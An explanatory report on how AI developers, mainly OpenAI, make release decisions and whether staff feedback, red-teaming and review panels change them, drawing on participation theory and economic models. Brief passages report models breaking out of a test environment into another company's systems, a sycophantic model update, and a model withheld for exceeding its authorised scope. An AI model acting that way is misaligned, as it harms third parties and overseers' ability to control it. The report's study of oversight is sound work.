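# Whether internal staff input channels can influence AI release decisions

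## How release decisions are made and what it means for staff to take part

AI developers are companies that train AI models and offer them to the public, businesses or governments. Well-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A developer tests a model before releasing it, and many of the testers are its own employees. They talk to the model, try to make it fail, read test results, sit on review panels and answer surveys. An internal channel is any arrangement, such as these, through which employees give their views on a model to the people who decide on its release.

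A release decision settles whether to make a model available outside the company, and usually also when, to whom and with what safeguards. Management usually makes this decision, and most internal channels for staff input exist only because management set them up. A developer can therefore ask every employee for an opinion and still do what it had already planned.

### From a finished model to a release

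OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release process in unusual detail. The company published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has finished basic training and trains it further, first on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate for release.

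OpenAI first tests the candidate model with what it calls offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Employees build and run such tests, but producing a score doesn't require anyone to give an opinion of the model.

Opinion enters the process through spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Internal experts spend what the company describes as significant time with each new model. These experts are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and they judge whether the model feels helpful and respectful in use. The checks are meant to catch what automated tests and user statistics miss.

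In OpenAI's 2025 process, a bad result on a safety evaluation could block a launch. The tests that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, and it checked its most capable models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For those models, and for risky new products, it added red-teaming, in which employees and outsiders deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. OpenAI tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

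The last step was an A/B test. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage with those for the existing model. These results could conflict with employees' earlier judgments, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update although some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off.

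Employees took part in this process at several points, but their input carried very unequal weight. Under rules fixed in advance, a failed safety evaluation blocked release until someone resolved the failure, while a model designer's unease was one consideration among others.

Later accounts from OpenAI describe a longer process with earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into stages according to who can use the model. During research, the model stays in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, people outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

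The middle stage matters most for staff. Employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post. People who use a model this way may notice things that a short test session would not reveal. But letting staff use a model does not by itself create an internal channel for their observations to reach the people who make release decisions.

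System cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, suggest that the late stages of the process have changed too. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT 5.5* notes that OpenAI checked GPT-5.5 on a sample built to resemble real user traffic. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes the company's explanation that the preview was partly a test of whether the safeguards stopped misuse while still letting legitimate users work. A release can thus itself be a test, with paying customers doing some of what employees did before. The 2025 sequence is best read as a description of how OpenAI updated a chat model that year, and other developers may order their steps differently.

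### The kinds of internal channel

A feedback group consists of employees who use a model before release and report what they find. The team responsible for the model usually convenes the group, which may be limited to a few specialists or open to anyone in the company who is interested. Members give unstructured feedback, such as comments, screenshots and impressions of the model's tone. OpenAI's vibe checkers are a small feedback group of experts. Internal deployment could create a very broad group if the company collects what employees notice.

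Staff red-teaming gives decision-makers evidence that is harder to dismiss, because a successful attack leaves a prompt or method that others can repeat. A safety or security team usually organises it and looks for people with relevant skills. Outsiders also do much of the red-teaming. OpenAI stated in an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who between them spoke 45 languages. By November 2026 it also had teams of its strongest models attacking its containment systems, so the people who once tried every attack by hand may now spend more of their time reading the models' attempts.

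A review panel assesses a planned release and recommends what to do about it. Leadership convenes the panel and tends to fill it with senior people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one: in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company describes it as a cross-functional group of internal leaders whose recommendations on safeguards OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, but the group still appears in the company's November account.)

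Whoever runs a staff survey chooses who receives it and which questions it includes, and the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of recipients. If the questions cover only how useful a model is, employees have no place to say that it should not be released.

The distinction between assigned reviewers, whose job is to assess a release, and staff at large applies to all of these. Model designers on spot-check duty, professional red-teamers and safety panel members are assigned reviewers. They have time, access to the model and an audience that expects to hear from them. An engineer on another product who finds something alarming may have none of these. Counting the two groups together would make it almost trivially true that staff influence releases, because executives do not run evaluations personally and almost any safety decision rests on some employee's work. It is much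 less clear whether employees without a reviewing job can change a release.

Assigned reviewers sometimes have the authority to interrupt work on a model, but this does not extend to deciding whether to release it. Under monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, safety, security and research teams receive alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries during training. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

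Internal channels also differ from whistleblowing, in which an employee takes a concern to a regulator, a journalist or the public. The same concern can go through both. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who told reporters that employees had raised worries about the company's security with its top leaders and board for years. Only the warnings to leaders and the board went through an internal channel.

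Outside assessors who work within a company blur this line somewhat, because an employee who talks to one reaches an outsider with the company's permission and partly on the company's terms. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a first group of four, who can talk to researchers and engineers (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But one of them, Apollo Research, may publish what it learns from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

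### Being told, being asked and having a say

Informing staff, consulting them and letting them participate are different, though companies often call all three participation. Management informs staff when it tells them about a release. It consults them when it hears their views before making the decision alone. Staff participate when they share the power to decide, such as through a vote, a veto or a right to withhold a required agreement.

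The best-known scheme for telling these apart comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes, in which officials had to involve poor residents in some way. The bottom two of her ladder's eight rungs are manipulation, where officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support, and therapy, where officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem. Arnstein counts neither as participation. She groups the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and advise but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents actual power.

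Arnstein calls consultation a sham if nothing else accompanies it, because it gives no assurance that anyone will take people's views into account. She also criticizes repeated surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, because most of the women answered without knowing what else was available. Had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, she suggests, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Similarly, employees who do not know that a release can be delayed may ask only for a bug fix.

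Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, she wrote, and neither officials nor residents are a single bloc. Engineers at an AI company also have more power than the residents she described, because they have scarce skills and can take them elsewhere. The ladder still applies fairly well to AI companies, because it sorts arrangements by who decides, and Arnstein herself expected people to make the same demands of big business.

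*Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, Pateman's Oxford doctoral thesis (1970), distinguishes three kinds of participation in the factory. Pseudo-participation refers to techniques for getting employees to accept what management has already decided. She points out that in many experiments on supervision, a leader won acceptance of a decision by letting the group discuss it, which created a feeling of participation. In partial participation, the parties influence each other but one of them keeps the final power to decide. In full participation, every member of the deciding body has "equal power to determine the outcome of decisions".

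Most of what Pateman calls partial participation is consultation in the sense given above, because management still decides. But she has a good reason for using the wider term, because someone who can influence a decision is in a different position from someone who attends a meeting about a decision that has already been made, even if neither has a vote.

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines information as the employer's transmission of data to employees' representatives so that they can acquaint themselves with a subject and examine it. It defines consultation as an "exchange of views and establishment of dialogue" between the representatives and the employer. Consultation must take place at an appropriate time, and the representatives must be able to meet the relevant level of management and receive a response to their opinion, with reasons. For decisions likely to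 change work organisation or contracts substantially, the parties must consult with a view to reaching agreement. The Directive does not define participation and leaves participation rights to national law. Its listed subjects do not include product releases as such, so it is useful for AI releases mainly as a standard for what consulting someone involves.

To illustrate the differences, suppose nine employees of an AI developer have tried a new model for two weeks and found that it sometimes deletes users' files without asking. They want to hold the launch until the developer fixes this, but management wants to launch on Thursday.

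| Arrangement | What the panel can do | What follows from its objection | Arnstein's rung | Pateman's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Hear management defend a launch it has already settled | Nothing, though management can mention the panel in public | Manipulation | Pseudo |
| Information | Read the test results and the launch date | Nothing; the panel has no route for a reply | Informing | Pseudo |
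| Consultation | Give an opinion while the date is still open | Management may weigh it or ignore it | Consultation | Partial, if the opinion can sway anyone |
| Consultation on the Directive's terms | Also meet the people who decide | Management must answer with reasons, then decides | Consultation | Partial |
| Minority seats | Send three members to a committee with four executives | The executives can outvote them | Placation | Partial |
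| Required agreement | Withhold consent | The launch waits until both sides settle | Partnership | Between partial and full |
| Staff decision | Decide on the launch | The launch does not happen on Thursday | Delegated power or citizen control | Full, if all members have an equal vote |

Every row has the same file-deleting fault and the same quality of evidence from the panel. The rows differ only in what management must do next. The row for required agreement also shows a gap in Pateman's scheme. Neither side can decide alone, so this is not partial participation, but full participation requires one body of equals and here there are still two sides.

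For the committee with minority seats, the difference between a seat and power can be put in numbers. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, sets out a measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised for bodies in which voting alone determines the outcome. Imagine the voters joining a proposal one after another, in every possible order. The voter whose support first makes the proposal pass is pivotal. A voter's power is then

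P = m(i) / n!

where n is the number of voters, n! the number of possible orders, and m(i) the number of orders in which voter i is pivotal.

Suppose the four executives always vote together, so they act as one voter with four votes, alongside three employees with one vote each. These four voters can line up in 24 orders. If a launch needs four of the seven votes, the executives are pivotal in every order, so their power is 1 and each employee's is 0. If it needs five, the executives are pivotal in 18 orders, so their power falls to three quarters and each employee's rises to one twelfth. If it needs all seven, each of the four voters has a power of one quarter. The employees' power therefore depends on the threshold, even though they have three seats in every case. The measure leaves out persuasion, so employees with a power of 0 cannot change the result with their votes but might still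 influence it with their arguments.

Arnstein's example of partnership shows that sharing power can involve much more than a vote. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation held five of eleven seats on the proposed policy committee, and officials had to negotiate any differences with it before submitting plans to the city council. The organisation also had more than $20,000 a month for its own organisers, planners and technicians. The equivalent for a release panel would be its own testers and computing budget, so that it would not have to rely on results selected by the people who want to launch.

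Staff can also have strong voting rights over a narrow range of decisions. Pateman describes the Glacier Metal Company, a British engineering firm whose works councils had to agree unanimously to any change of policy, which formally gave every group a veto. But the councils usually dealt with matters such as wage systems, redundancy and night shifts, while the directors and management decided top-level policy. Employees at an AI company could similarly have a binding vote on workplace rules but no vote on releases.

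### What counts as influence

Influence, for an AI release, means that staff input made a difference to the decision. The difference can take four forms:

- the developer stopped the release;
- the developer delayed it;
- the developer narrowed it, for instance to fewer customers or fewer functions;
- the developer added safeguards.

In each case it must also be true that the change would not have happened without the input. (Staff can also talk management into releasing something sooner or more widely. That is influence in the ordinary sense, but the concern here is with restraint.)

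The second condition matters most, since releases change for many reasons. In 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, two of the four forms. It did so at the US government's request, as Nair (2026) reported in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*. An employee who had argued for a delay that week would have got the desired result without causing it. Later that year the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This statement gives a safety reason for stopping the release, but it does not show whether a fixed test threshold, an executive's judgement or an employee's objection was decisive.

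Asking staff for their views is not evidence that those views influence the decision. Arnstein observed that officials counted how many residents came to a meeting or answered a questionnaire, though those residents had only "participated in participation". A developer that says several hundred employees tried a model before launch is also only counting participants. Thanking testers is even weaker evidence, because a manager can sincerely thank a tester for a report and still launch on schedule. Access to powerful people is only slightly stronger evidence. The OpenAI employees who were worried about security reached the top leaders and the board, but some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. One person told the reporters that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. But in July, OpenAI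 models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that incident explains the move at least as well as years of warnings do.

Feeling heard is the most misleading sign of influence, because staff can feel heard when they have no influence at all. Pateman concluded from the workplace evidence that even pseudo-participation seemed to raise people's confidence somewhat. She thought real participation would probably do more, partly because pretending to involve people can raise expectations that management then fails to meet. A staff survey in which most respondents say that leaders listen is therefore evidence about morale, since it could produce the same result at a company where no employee had ever changed a launch date.

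Arnstein reports a more convincing case from Denver. Professional planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who did. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The case is convincing because the account includes the plan from before the residents spoke, the new information in their objection, and a different plan that answered it. The account also comes from the programme's technical director, who had little to gain by admitting the mistake. The residents had no vote, so consultation can sometimes work, despite Arnstein's low opinion of it.

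Few records show whether staff objections changed an AI release. A developer seldom publishes the launch plan it had before its staff objected, and nobody can rerun the decision without the objection. Political scientists have long faced the same problem. Dahl (1957) warned in *The Concept of Power* that a formal definition of power requires observations that may not always, or even frequently, be possible. In practice, the case that staff had influence has to rest on dated documents, accounts from people on both sides of the decision, and how well rival explanations fit.

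Staff can also influence a decision without any visible change. Pateman gives the example of a management that never puts a wage cut on its list of options because it knows the union is too strong. The union has influenced the decision without taking part in it, and no meeting or memo records this. Similarly, managers at an AI developer may drop a launch plan before anyone else sees it because they expect their safety researchers to resign over it. Counts of recorded objections and changed launches miss such cases.

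## Theory: when advice without a vote changes a decision

Employees without a vote on a release can still change it if the executives who decide believe them and have a reason to act on what they hear. Economists have studied both conditions, usually by analysing a boss and a subordinate with different information and goals. They had ordinary firms in mind, so applying their results to AI releases takes some care.

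### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

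The theory starts with a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one is so bad that neither person would pick one without knowing more. The boss's favourite project would earn her a profit B. The subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit b, such as new skills, better career prospects or an easier job. She can expect only a fraction α of B if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect only a fraction β of b if hers does. The closer α and β are to 1, the better their aims match.

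Both people then investigate. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The subordinate makes a recommendation and the boss decides. If she has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If only he has learned them, she accepts his recommendation, because a fraction of B is better than nothing. Her expected profit, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

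E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second half of the formula covers cases where the subordinate has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if an executive has a 30% chance of working out for herself what to do about a release and a staff panel has an 80% chance, the panel's recommendation decides the outcome 56% of the time, even though the panel has no vote. If the executive's own chance rises to 90%, that figure falls to 8%.

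This is the best case for advisory channels. Executives at a large developer have many things to decide, and people who have spent weeks testing a model will often know more about it than the executives do. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates work harder when their boss interferes less. A tester who expects the executive to make up her own mind has less reason to look hard for problems, so an overloaded executive may get better testing than one who checks everything.

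However, the subordinate in this theory is the person who proposes the project, and in an AI company that is often the product team that wants to launch. An executive who approves the launch plan because she knows too little to judge it gives real authority to the product team, not the safety reviewers. Reviewers fit the subordinate's role only if they recommend a plan themselves, such as a limited preview or a month's delay.

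Urgency makes this difference larger. Aghion and Tirole show that when a product will soon be obsolete, the boss checks a proposal only cursorily before accepting it. If the proposal is to launch, pressure from competitors strengthens the people who want to launch. A subordinate whose project would not suit the boss might even submit it late to leave her less time to overrule him, though the lateness could make her suspicious. Reviewers can also lose influence by starting late. Aghion and Tirole compare company directors to outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. A review panel that first sees a model in the week of the launch is in much the same position.

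Another difference is the default outcome. In the theory, the boss does nothing if neither the boss nor the subordinate is informed, but a company that has already set a launch date will release the model unless somebody stops it.

### When better information is not enough

Advice has little influence when the decider is already well informed. An executive who has read the test results and still prefers to launch has no need to defer to a panel that read the same results.

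It also loses force when aims differ strongly. The boss defers only because she expects the subordinate's favourite to leave her better off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole consider a variation in which one of the projects he might propose would lose her money. She then accepts his proposal only after he shows her evidence that rules out the losing project. Similarly, an executive who suspects that the reviewers would hold back any model will want proof from them rather than trust their judgement.

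Different aims can also make subordinates keep quiet. Suppose the subordinate knows something early on that would make the boss's own investigation easier. If she learns the facts, she chooses her favourite and he gets β × b. If she stays ignorant, he can hope to steer her and get e × b. He therefore gains from telling her only if

β > e

A tester does better to say nothing if he expects to get 30% of what he wants from a well-informed executive but has a 60% chance of steering an uninformed one. In the basic version of the theory, giving the tester the formal right to decide removes this problem, because the executive can no longer use the tester's information to overrule him. But when their aims are close enough, leaving that right with the executive can encourage the tester to speak.

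Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' real authority by counting how often their bosses overrule them, but they warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people stop proposing what they know will be rejected. If executives at an AI developer have never overruled a safety reviewer, the reviewers may have a great deal of real authority, or they may have stopped objecting.

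### Why executives discount cautious advice

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A reviewer's remark that a model "seems risky" is close to this. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender reports on it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender never reports exactly what he knows if the two want different things. He divides the range of possible facts into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more information can get through. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem itself.)

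Suppose that before a release, reviewers report the severity of a model's risks to executives on a scale from 0 to 1. Executives want safeguards that exactly match the severity, while reviewers want safeguards 0.05 higher. If executives took every report at face value, reviewers who found a severity of 0.60 would report 0.65. Executives would learn to subtract 0.05, reviewers would add more, and the exact numbers would soon be uninformative. Broad categories remain informative because a reviewer who exaggerates has to report a whole category higher, which would usually lead to far more safeguards than the reviewer wants.

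The table shows how many categories can survive if every severity is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred safeguards.

| Extra safeguards that reviewers want | Most categories that stay credible | The categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30; 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.10; 0.10 to 1 |
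| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the report is worthless |

The categories get wider towards the top because executives know that the reviewers lean towards caution. When reviewers who want 0.05 more give their gravest warning, the true severity may be anything from 0.47 to 1, and executives do best to aim for the middle, about 0.73. An all-clear from the same reviewers is much more precise. The pattern reverses for a product team that leans towards launching, so its alarm would be more precise than a safety team's.

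Even when reviewers and executives have similar aims, warnings may have no effect. If executives ignore all warnings, reviewers have no reason to word them carefully, and executives are then right to ignore them. This can persist even when both sides are acting reasonably.

This problem is much smaller when executives can check the evidence. *Strategic Information Transmission* concerns claims that nobody can verify, but economists have also studied evidence that people can hide but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces that approach to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. The repeatable attacks that red-teamers find are evidence of this kind. When a model designer reports only that a model feels slightly off, the designer's general caution therefore matters much more than a red-teamer's does.

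In theory, giving reviewers the decision is not always better than having them advise. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to investigate. If he has the right to decide, he finds out what suits him best and does it. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such research. In some settings he therefore looks for information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then works better than handing over the decision. Similarly, a safety team without a veto may test for failures that would also worry the sales department. Deimen and Szalay's result conflicts somewhat with Aghion and Tirole's finding that people investigate harder when they have the right to decide. Reviewers may investigate less as advisers than they would with a veto, but their findings can be more useful to executives.

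### The same warning at two companies

Executives may believe a warning completely and still launch. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose 5% of models that are ready for launch have a serious flaw, and testers flag 40% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw, and testers flag 20 of those. They also flag 95 of the 950 sound models. Of the 115 flagged models, 20 have the flaw, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 17%.

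Whether the executives should launch depends on what a flawed launch costs them. If it costs k times what a sound launch gains, launching pays as long as the chance of a flaw is below

1 / (1 + k)

The 115 flagged models contain 4 flawed ones for every 19 sound ones, so it is convenient to count in groups of 23.

| Cost of a flawed launch | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw | Result of launching 23 flagged models | Decision after a flag |
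|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 19 − 16 = +3 | Launch |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 19 − 36 = −17 | Stop |

Both companies would launch without a flag. Their testers are equally good, and their executives believe the testers equally. The flag stops the launch only at the company where the loss from a flaw is nine times the gain. Influence therefore depends on the decider's threshold as well as on the quality of the advice. With these testers, a flag changes the decision only if the loss is between about 5 and 28 times the gain. Below that range the executives launch even if the testers raise a flag, and above it they do not launch even when the testers find nothing.

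The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If a flawed model mainly hurts people outside the company, executives may judge the harm to be four times the gain while their staff judge it to be nine times. Both groups can agree that the model has a 17% chance of being flawed and still disagree about launching it. The staff then have a motive to claim the chance is 25%, so executives discount their estimates.

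At the company with the 20% limit, slightly better testing would let a flag stop the launch. The flag would have to be at least 4.75 times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one, and at present it is 4 times as likely. The testers could also ask for a delay instead of a cancellation. Suppose a two-week delay loses a fifth of the gain and reliably reveals any flaw. After a flag, launching at once carries an expected loss from flaws of about 0.7 times the gain, so the delay is worthwhile. Without a flag, the expected loss is only about 0.14 times the gain, which is less than the delay would lose. Staff may therefore have influence when they ask for a delay or an extra safeguard, even if the same warning would not be enough to cancel the launch.

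Real executives may need a stronger warning than these calculations suggest, because people in laboratory experiments often give advice less weight than it deserves.

### False alarms

In the example, 95 of the 115 flags are false alarms. This is mostly because the flaw is rare, and it does not mean the testers are careless. But an executive who remembers the last ten flags will probably remember that about eight were false alarms.

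Testers can catch more flaws by flagging more readily, but each flag is then weaker evidence of a flaw. Suppose they now flag 80% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones. They catch twice as many flaws as before, but a flag is only twice as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one, so it raises the chance of a flaw to just 9.5%. That is below the more cautious company's 10% limit, so even that company launches despite a flag, and the testers no longer have any influence on the decision.

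Kolotilin (2011) found the same kind of trade-off in a more general setting. A sender decides in advance how to disclose information to a receiver, who has private information and chooses between two actions. The more often the sender gives the message that favours his preferred action, the less likely the receiver is to take that action when she gets the message. Similarly, if reviewers who want launches held warn more often, each warning is slightly less likely to get a launch held.

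Kolotilin also found that a better-informed receiver is sometimes easier to influence. Suppose an executive at the company with the 20% limit has heard something that makes her put the chance of a flaw at 7% before the testers report. A flag raised under the testers' original, stricter standard now takes her estimate to 23% and stops the launch. This is compatible with Aghion and Tirole's theory because their informed boss knows everything and needs no advice, whereas this executive has learned only enough to think a flaw more likely.

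A channel with many false alarms can still be worth having. If the executives respond to each of the original 115 flags with the two-week delay, the total loss from the delays is 23 times the gain from one launch. But they avoid 20 flawed launches, which would have done harm equal to 80 times that gain, even using the lower value for the harm from a flaw. Executives may undervalue the channel because they notice every delay but not the harm that a delay prevented. If staff find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the launch goes well and looks much like one that followed a false alarm.

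### The threat to leave

Employees can also change the consequences of a decision for the managers who make it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change things by complaining, arguing or organising. Voice usually takes more time and effort, and loyalty makes people more willing to try it before they leave. Hirschman argued that the threat to leave gives voice much of its force, because a manager who can ignore a complaint may not be able to ignore losing the person who made it.

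Advice works by changing what executives believe about the model. A threat to resign can work even if they think the employee is wrong, because it raises the cost of launching. At the company with the 20% limit, launching despite a flag gains about 0.13 times the profit from a sound launch. If the launch would make a few researchers leave, and replacing them would cost more than that gain, the executives do better to wait. A threat to resign can therefore easily change a close decision, but it would do little if the launch were clearly profitable.

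A threat to resign works only if executives believe it. Employees give up nothing by making the threat, so executives have little reason to believe it until somebody resigns. They will also learn little from an employee who threatens to leave over every launch, just as they learn little from a tester who flags every model. The threat is stronger when the employee has scarce skills and weaker when resigning would mean losing shares, though someone who gives up a lot of money to leave shows that the concern is sincere.

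Leaving can also weaken the influence of the people who stay. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. Some AI workers have resigned over safety, and each resignation may have alarmed management but also left one fewer internal critic of the next release. Easy exit therefore both helps and hurts internal critics, since their complaints have the most influence when they could leave but have not yet done so.

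### Deciding before the launch is near

At OpenAI in 2025, failed safety evaluations could block a launch, which is an example of a blocking criterion. Such a criterion can use the same evidence as a judgement made in the last week before a launch, but the company sets the threshold earlier.

The highest chance of a flaw that a company will accept tends to rise near a launch. Suppose the more cautious company learns that a competitor is about to release a similar model, and that launching first would double its gain. A flawed launch now costs 4.5 times the gain instead of 9, so the highest acceptable chance of a flaw rises from 10% to 18%. The testers' flag still means a 17% chance, which is now below the limit, so the company launches without anyone disputing the testers' finding or breaking a promise. If the company had made the flag a blocking criterion in the spring, it would have delayed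 the launch.

The rule works only if executives follow it when they would prefer to break it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a boss who would like to promise that she will overrule her subordinates only in important matters, because the promise would encourage them to work. The promise is not credible in a one-off decision, because once she is informed she will overrule them whenever it suits her. But a patient boss who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for keeping it. A developer that releases models often is in a similar position, because staff will remember whether it followed its own criteria last time. This is some reason to expect the developer to keep to a fixed rule, but a weaker one when a single release matters more than all the later ones.

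The company can also make the rule hard to break. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop him later only with great difficulty. She therefore steps in only when the stakes justify the effort. In a release decision, reviewers could place a hold that executives may lift only by, for example, defending the decision in writing to the board. The executives would keep the final word, but they would probably not use it just to save a few days.

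A fixed criterion strict enough to stop every flawed model will also stop many sound ones, and executives cannot make exceptions without weakening it. It also covers only the flaws that somebody thought to write down. Aghion and Tirole assume that people cannot describe future projects well enough to contract on them, so they can settle in advance only who will decide. The same problem arises when a new AI model fails in a way that nobody has tested for. A written threshold does not help with such a failure, so whether the launch goes ahead depends on who has the right to hold it.

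## What developers' written rules give their staff

AI developers set out how they test and restrict their most capable models in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. These documents also establish, at least on paper, who has the right to delay a release. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks, but the companies write them and can mostly change them.

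OpenAI works under two such documents. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers the risks the company considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The newer document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of who decides on a release.

### From test results to the board at OpenAI

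Before releasing any covered model, OpenAI first runs scalable evaluations, its term for automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. It sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group then judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. High means the model would add significantly to existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical means it could open up a new one. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

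A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or tighter conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

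OpenAI defines only part of its requirement for adequate safeguards in advance, which weakens it as a criterion for blocking a release. It sets warning levels for the tests and a target for each safeguard. But deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk would be too much. An executive who wants to launch can therefore satisfy the rule by deciding that the safeguards are good enough.

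The Safety Advisory Group has little protection from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who opposes a launch may therefore need the same executives to renew their appointment within a year. Under the framework, leadership can also act without the group, and the group cannot "filibuster". An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had put all its safety governance under the group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired, and that the one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

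Even so, the group could have a good deal of real authority, because its members read two detailed reports on each release and a busy chief executive may not. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group is more likely to narrow a release or add safeguards than to stop it.

OpenAI's board has the formal power to overturn the chief executive's decision and order a different course. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required the new corporation's directors to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A director who follows this rule would not count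 the profit lost through a delay, so a weaker warning should be enough to stop a launch than at an ordinary company.

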